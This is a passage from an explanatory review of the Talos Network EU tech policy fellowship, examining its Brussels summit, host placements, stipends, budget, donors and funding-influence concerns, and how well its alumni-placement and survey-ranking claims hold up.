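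Organisers have changed the summit's format several times. The first cohort had one week in Brussels in 2022. For 2023, Training for Good planned two weeks, one before the reading group and one after. The June week would introduce fellows to Brussels and help them set goals, and in the September week they would use what they had read to develop a policy proposal. *Applications for EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2024 now open* (Jan-Willem, 2023) advertised a single ten-day summit for the early 2024 cohort, although the organisers called it "week-long" in a later recruitment post. Since summer 2024, they have announced seven-day summits.

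One trip is cheaper and easier to fit around a job or a PhD. But fellows now do all their reading before they have seen the institutions at work, and the June week would have given them a practical sense of what to look for. They do arrive knowing enough to ask an AI Office official a good question, though.

Talos says participants consistently rate the summit as one of the most valuable parts of the fellowship. It gave no figures for this claim, which appeared in a fundraising appeal asking donors for €1,000 to send each fellow to Brussels. The claim is believable, and it fits a first-cohort member's comment under the 2023 announcement that the time in Brussels had shown how AI governance works in practice. But people tend to rate an intense week with new friends highly, whether or not it helps them find work. A better test would be whether fellows are still in touch a year later with the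 people they met. Mason-Williams, at least, still helps organise alumni events in London.

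## Placements: hosts, pay and results

During a placement, the host directs the fellow's work and Talos pays for it. An intern may do similar work, but usually has to find the post alone and depends on the employer for pay. For example, three EU research partnerships offered traineeships in their communications teams from October 2026 at €1,539 a month, according to Magnet.me's *Traineeships 2026* (2026). A placement is less secure than a permanent job because the host doesn't have to keep the fellow afterwards.

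A placement also offers less freedom than a research grant. Seasonal fellows at GovAI, a research centre, work on a project of their choice, according to GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026). In 2022 Training for Good promised its fellows designated tasks with clear goals, and a seat in team meetings so they could see what a career in the field was like. Someone with their own research idea would probably be happier at GovAI.

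Matching depends on hosts' needs as well as fellows' preferences. Applicants state which track they prefer, Talos looks for a host that could use their skills, and the host may interview them. In its spring 2026 call, Talos Network warned that placement-track fellows who found no host would move to the training track. They would still take the course and attend the summit but would lose several months of pay. Fellows who resign from a job before a host confirms therefore risk being left without that income.

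Nobody outside Talos knows how often this happens. Conrad mentioned 17 existing think tank placements in an appeal that planned for 35 to 40 fellows over two cohorts. If 17 was the total for a whole year, fewer than half the fellows could have had one, though some would not have wanted one. In a later appeal, Talos Network wrote that it matches its "top fellows" with hosts, which also suggests there are not enough placements for everyone.

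### The hosts

That appeal names thirteen hosts. They fall into four rough groups, although several do both research and campaigning.

| Kind of host | Hosts that Talos names |
|---|---|
| Think tanks covering many areas of EU policy | Centre for European Policy Studies, European Policy Centre |
| Think tanks and research groups focused on technology | Ada Lovelace Institute, Centre for Future Generations, The Future Society, Interface, Pour Demain, SaferAI |
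| Advocacy groups | Center for Democracy and Technology, Future of Life Institute, Open Markets Institute |
| International organisations and groups that work with them | OECD.AI, Simon Institute |

The only intergovernmental host on the list is OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The list includes no national ministries or EU institutions. Talos says it also places fellows in governments, but these placements are probably rare, since it wrote the appeal largely to raise money for them. In its publicity, Talos mentions the EU's AI Office as a place where former fellows have found jobs.

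Two of the 2022 hosts, the Centre for European Policy Studies and The Future Society, were still on the list for spring 2026. Hosts probably wouldn't keep taking fellows who were a burden, but they provide little more than a desk and a supervisor's time, so taking another fellow is weaker evidence of quality than hiring one with their own money. Conrad wrote that many placements turn into full-time jobs but didn't give a number, which would be better evidence of how hosts rate the fellows than any testimonial.

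Three fellows joined the Centre for Future Generations in October 2025. Zoe Kratira, who has a background in machine learning, joined the Advanced AI team to research AI safety and EU policy. Jonathan Jacqueminet, who came from economics and public policy, joined the same team to do policy research and outreach. Thomas van Damme, who had earlier measured resilience to misinformation at the University of Antwerp, joined the Tech Foresight team to expand its work on AI scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how the technology might develop. The centre published these descriptions as the fellows arrived, so they cover planned work and not results.

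Talos says that fellows on placement often write papers that "steer the conversation in Brussels", but its appeal doesn't name one. Such papers are hard to trace because think tanks rarely say which of a report's authors were on placement. Mason-Williams's paper on reproducibility isn't an example, since he wrote it after the fellowship and not for a host. Talos could easily publish a list of these papers so that donors could judge the work.

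### Pay and costs

Stipends rose after the first year. The 2023 figures below come from Training for Good's *Apply now for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023*.

| Cohort | Monthly stipend | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €1,250–1,750 | Up to 4 months |
| 2023 | €1,750–2,250 | Up to 6 months |
| Summer 2024 | €2,000 | 4–6 months |
| Spring 2025 | Amount not stated | 4–6 months |
| Spring 2026 | Amount not stated | 4–6 months |

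The 2024 pay rate was close to Belgium's gross minimum wage. The spring 2025 notice from Opportunities for Youth lists a stipend and the spring 2026 call lists a "paid" placement, but neither includes an amount, so applicants may want to ask about pay before they accept.

Talos tells donors that €20,000 funds a six-month junior placement, which limits a fellow's pay to about €3,300 a month. Some of that may go on relocation, administration or the employer's social contributions. In Belgium those contributions add roughly a quarter to an employee's salary, so a fellow employed there could earn at most about €2,700 a month before tax. By comparison, Bos's *Food Transition Fellowship* advertised €3,800 gross for a seven-month European fellowship in 2025, and Talos's Policy Leaders Programme pays €5,000.

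Low pay affects who can take part. The founders introduced stipends for people who could not otherwise afford to spend time exploring a policy career. €2,000 a month helps a recent graduate with low living costs, but it is much less useful to a machine learning engineer with a mortgage, the sort of person Talos would like to bring in from industry.

Talos projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026. It trains about 50 fellows a year and puts the cost of the Brussels summit at €1,000 per fellow, or €50,000 in total. Six-month placements for all 50 would cost another €1 million, or €20,000 each. More than half of the budget must therefore go on other things, such as staff, recruitment and the Policy Leaders Programme. An extra €20,000 may well fund another placement if there are already staff to arrange it, but the average cost of training and placing a fellow is higher. Calculating that average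 would require knowing how Talos divides its spending between programmes.

### The donors

The Long-Term Future Fund supported the 2022 cohort, and the EA Infrastructure Fund supported the 2023 cohort. Both funds distribute donations from the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, then became the main donor. It recommended two grants totalling $461,069 to Training for Good, for two cohorts and general costs, and later recommended $662,378 to Talos. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists two more worth $1,493,840. If none of these grants overlap, they total about $2.6 million.

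Other donors have been harder to find. Conrad's appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, raised nothing. In the later appeal, Talos expected about 80% of its 2026 budget to come from previous donors and asked the public for €200,000.

Talos argues that relying on one American donor limits where it can send people, because some government institutions and think tanks are wary of staff paid entirely by a single US source, and some have rules against it. Talos therefore planned to set the €200,000 aside for placements in European government institutions. It called the evidence that institutions care where funding comes from "early". It described government placements as arguably the most valuable counterfactually, but said it was unclear whether they did more good than think tank placements.

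The €200,000 would pay for ten junior placements. That could satisfy a ministry whose rules concern only who pays the fellows it hosts. It would do less to reassure a ministry worried about Talos itself, because the sum is 8% of the budget and the main donor would still pay for most of the staff who choose and train the fellows.

Public bodies have good reason to be careful about donor-funded fellows. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in American congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics objected that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from the harm AI was already doing. This concern is weaker at a think tank, which depends on grants anyway and publishes its arguments under its own name. In a ministry, a donor-funded fellow might draft text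 that everyone else takes to be neutral. But a ministry without its own experts may rely on lobbyists from the companies it regulates, who also have an agenda. An outside salary seems acceptable if the ministry chooses the fellow, sets the tasks and discloses who pays. It would be worse if donors decided which policy teams got extra people.

The Future of Life Institute has since given Talos a $129,000 grant for the fellowship, according to its July notice, *Talos Network* (2026). The money is enough for perhaps five to seven placements. It makes Talos a little less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but the new donor is also American.

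The institute gives Talos money, is on the list of hosts, and had people speaking at the spring 2025 summit. It also campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI, so it has an interest in what fellows come to believe and where they work. Its grant is only about 5% of Talos's annual budget, so it is unlikely that the institute could dictate the programme. But if Talos used the money to place a fellow there, the institute would in effect be getting a researcher for its own campaigns through a training charity. Talos could avoid this by barring donors from hosting the placements they fund, or it could at least publish who paid for each placement.

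### Where alumni go

Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni, or 70%, moved into roles in AI policy and safety between 2022 and 2025. In a 2026 job advertisement, Talos Network put the number of alumni at 130 and the share at "over 70%". It lists former fellows at the AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute, RAND Europe and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Others co-founded organisations, including the KIRA Center in Germany and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in France.

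The denominator of 83 looks sound. Conrad counted 66 graduates in his appeal for 2025, and the spring 2025 cohort had 20 fellows, which makes 86. Talos therefore seems to have divided by nearly everyone who had finished, not just those who answered a survey. This is the better method, because alumni with good news are more likely to reply.

It is harder to know what the 58 have in common because Talos describes their roles in three ways. It says they are "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety" in one place and to "AI safety" in another, and the 2026 advertisement describes them as "directly" shaping AI safety policy. An engineer who tests models at Apollo Research fits the second description better than the third. Talos doesn't explain whether it counts short contracts or people who worked in AI policy before applying, and it doesn't say what the other 25 alumni did.

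The 2026 figure, more than 70% of 130 people, or at least 92, is also hard to interpret because the 130 almost certainly include the spring 2026 cohort. The advertisement was online in August, but that cohort's placements were due to run until October. Talos may have counted placements as roles, in which case part of the result is the programme paying people to do AI policy. Or it may have calculated the percentage from older cohorts and applied it to everyone.

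Conrad's targets for 2030 were more than 400 graduates and more than 200 people moved into AI policy careers. That is a rate of about half, which is lower than the reported results. He may have expected the rate to fall as the programme grew, or had a stricter definition in mind.

Even a perfect count would not show what Talos caused, because many of the people it selects might have found such jobs anyway. In a made-up example where 14 out of 20 fellows find relevant jobs and 10 out of 20 applicants who narrowly missed a place do too, the fellowship would have added about four careers. Talos could collect real numbers by checking what happened to the 20 rejected applicants who came closest to getting a place in a cohort. Better still, it could draw lots among applicants it finds equally good and, two years later, compare those who got a place with those who did not.

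The 2023 job advertisement for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship promised an outside evaluation, but neither Training for Good nor Talos appears to have published it. Talos Network later looked for a consultant to measure its impact, partly to give staff reliable data for "fundraising applications and partner conversations". Charities normally want such data, but using it for fundraising is a reason to publish the method along with the headline figure. The 2026 advertisement does not cite any evaluation.

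### The 80,000 Hours survey

Talos says a 2025 survey "independently validated" its record by ranking it the "#2 source of AI policy talent globally", but the survey's published results don't support that description.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours heard from 38 people who run organisations working on AI safety. Its *Survey results* lists the programmes that respondents mentioned more than once as good ways to build skills. BlueDot's courses came first and the Talos Fellowship second, ahead of MATS, GovAI's fellowships and two others. The list isn't limited to policy programmes, since MATS mainly trains technical researchers, and it doesn't show where employers found their staff. The summary doesn't say how many people named each programme, so with 38 respondents, Talos may have come second with only a handful of mentions. Unless Talos saw results that 80,000 Hours did not publish, it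 should say that leaders in the field often recommend it, which is already a good result for a small European programme.

Another part of the survey is more favorable to Talos. Respondents said they had trouble hiring both people with policy experience and European citizens who know about AI. Talos selects for the second group and gives them some policy experience.

This is relevant to the reader's question about whether fellows do more good than the people who would otherwise have got their jobs. A September 2026 copy of Talos Network's appeal still shows no reply to that question. If employers can choose between many equally good candidates, a fellow who gets a post adds very little. If suitable Europeans are scarce, the next candidate may be much worse, or the post may stay empty for months. The runner-up may also take another job in the field, so the total number of people working on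 the problem still rises.

The survey suggests that scarcity is real, at least according to employers. But its respondents were describing the whole field in 2025, and Talos alone has since added dozens of people to the European part of it. Talos fellows may now be competing with each other for jobs in Brussels.
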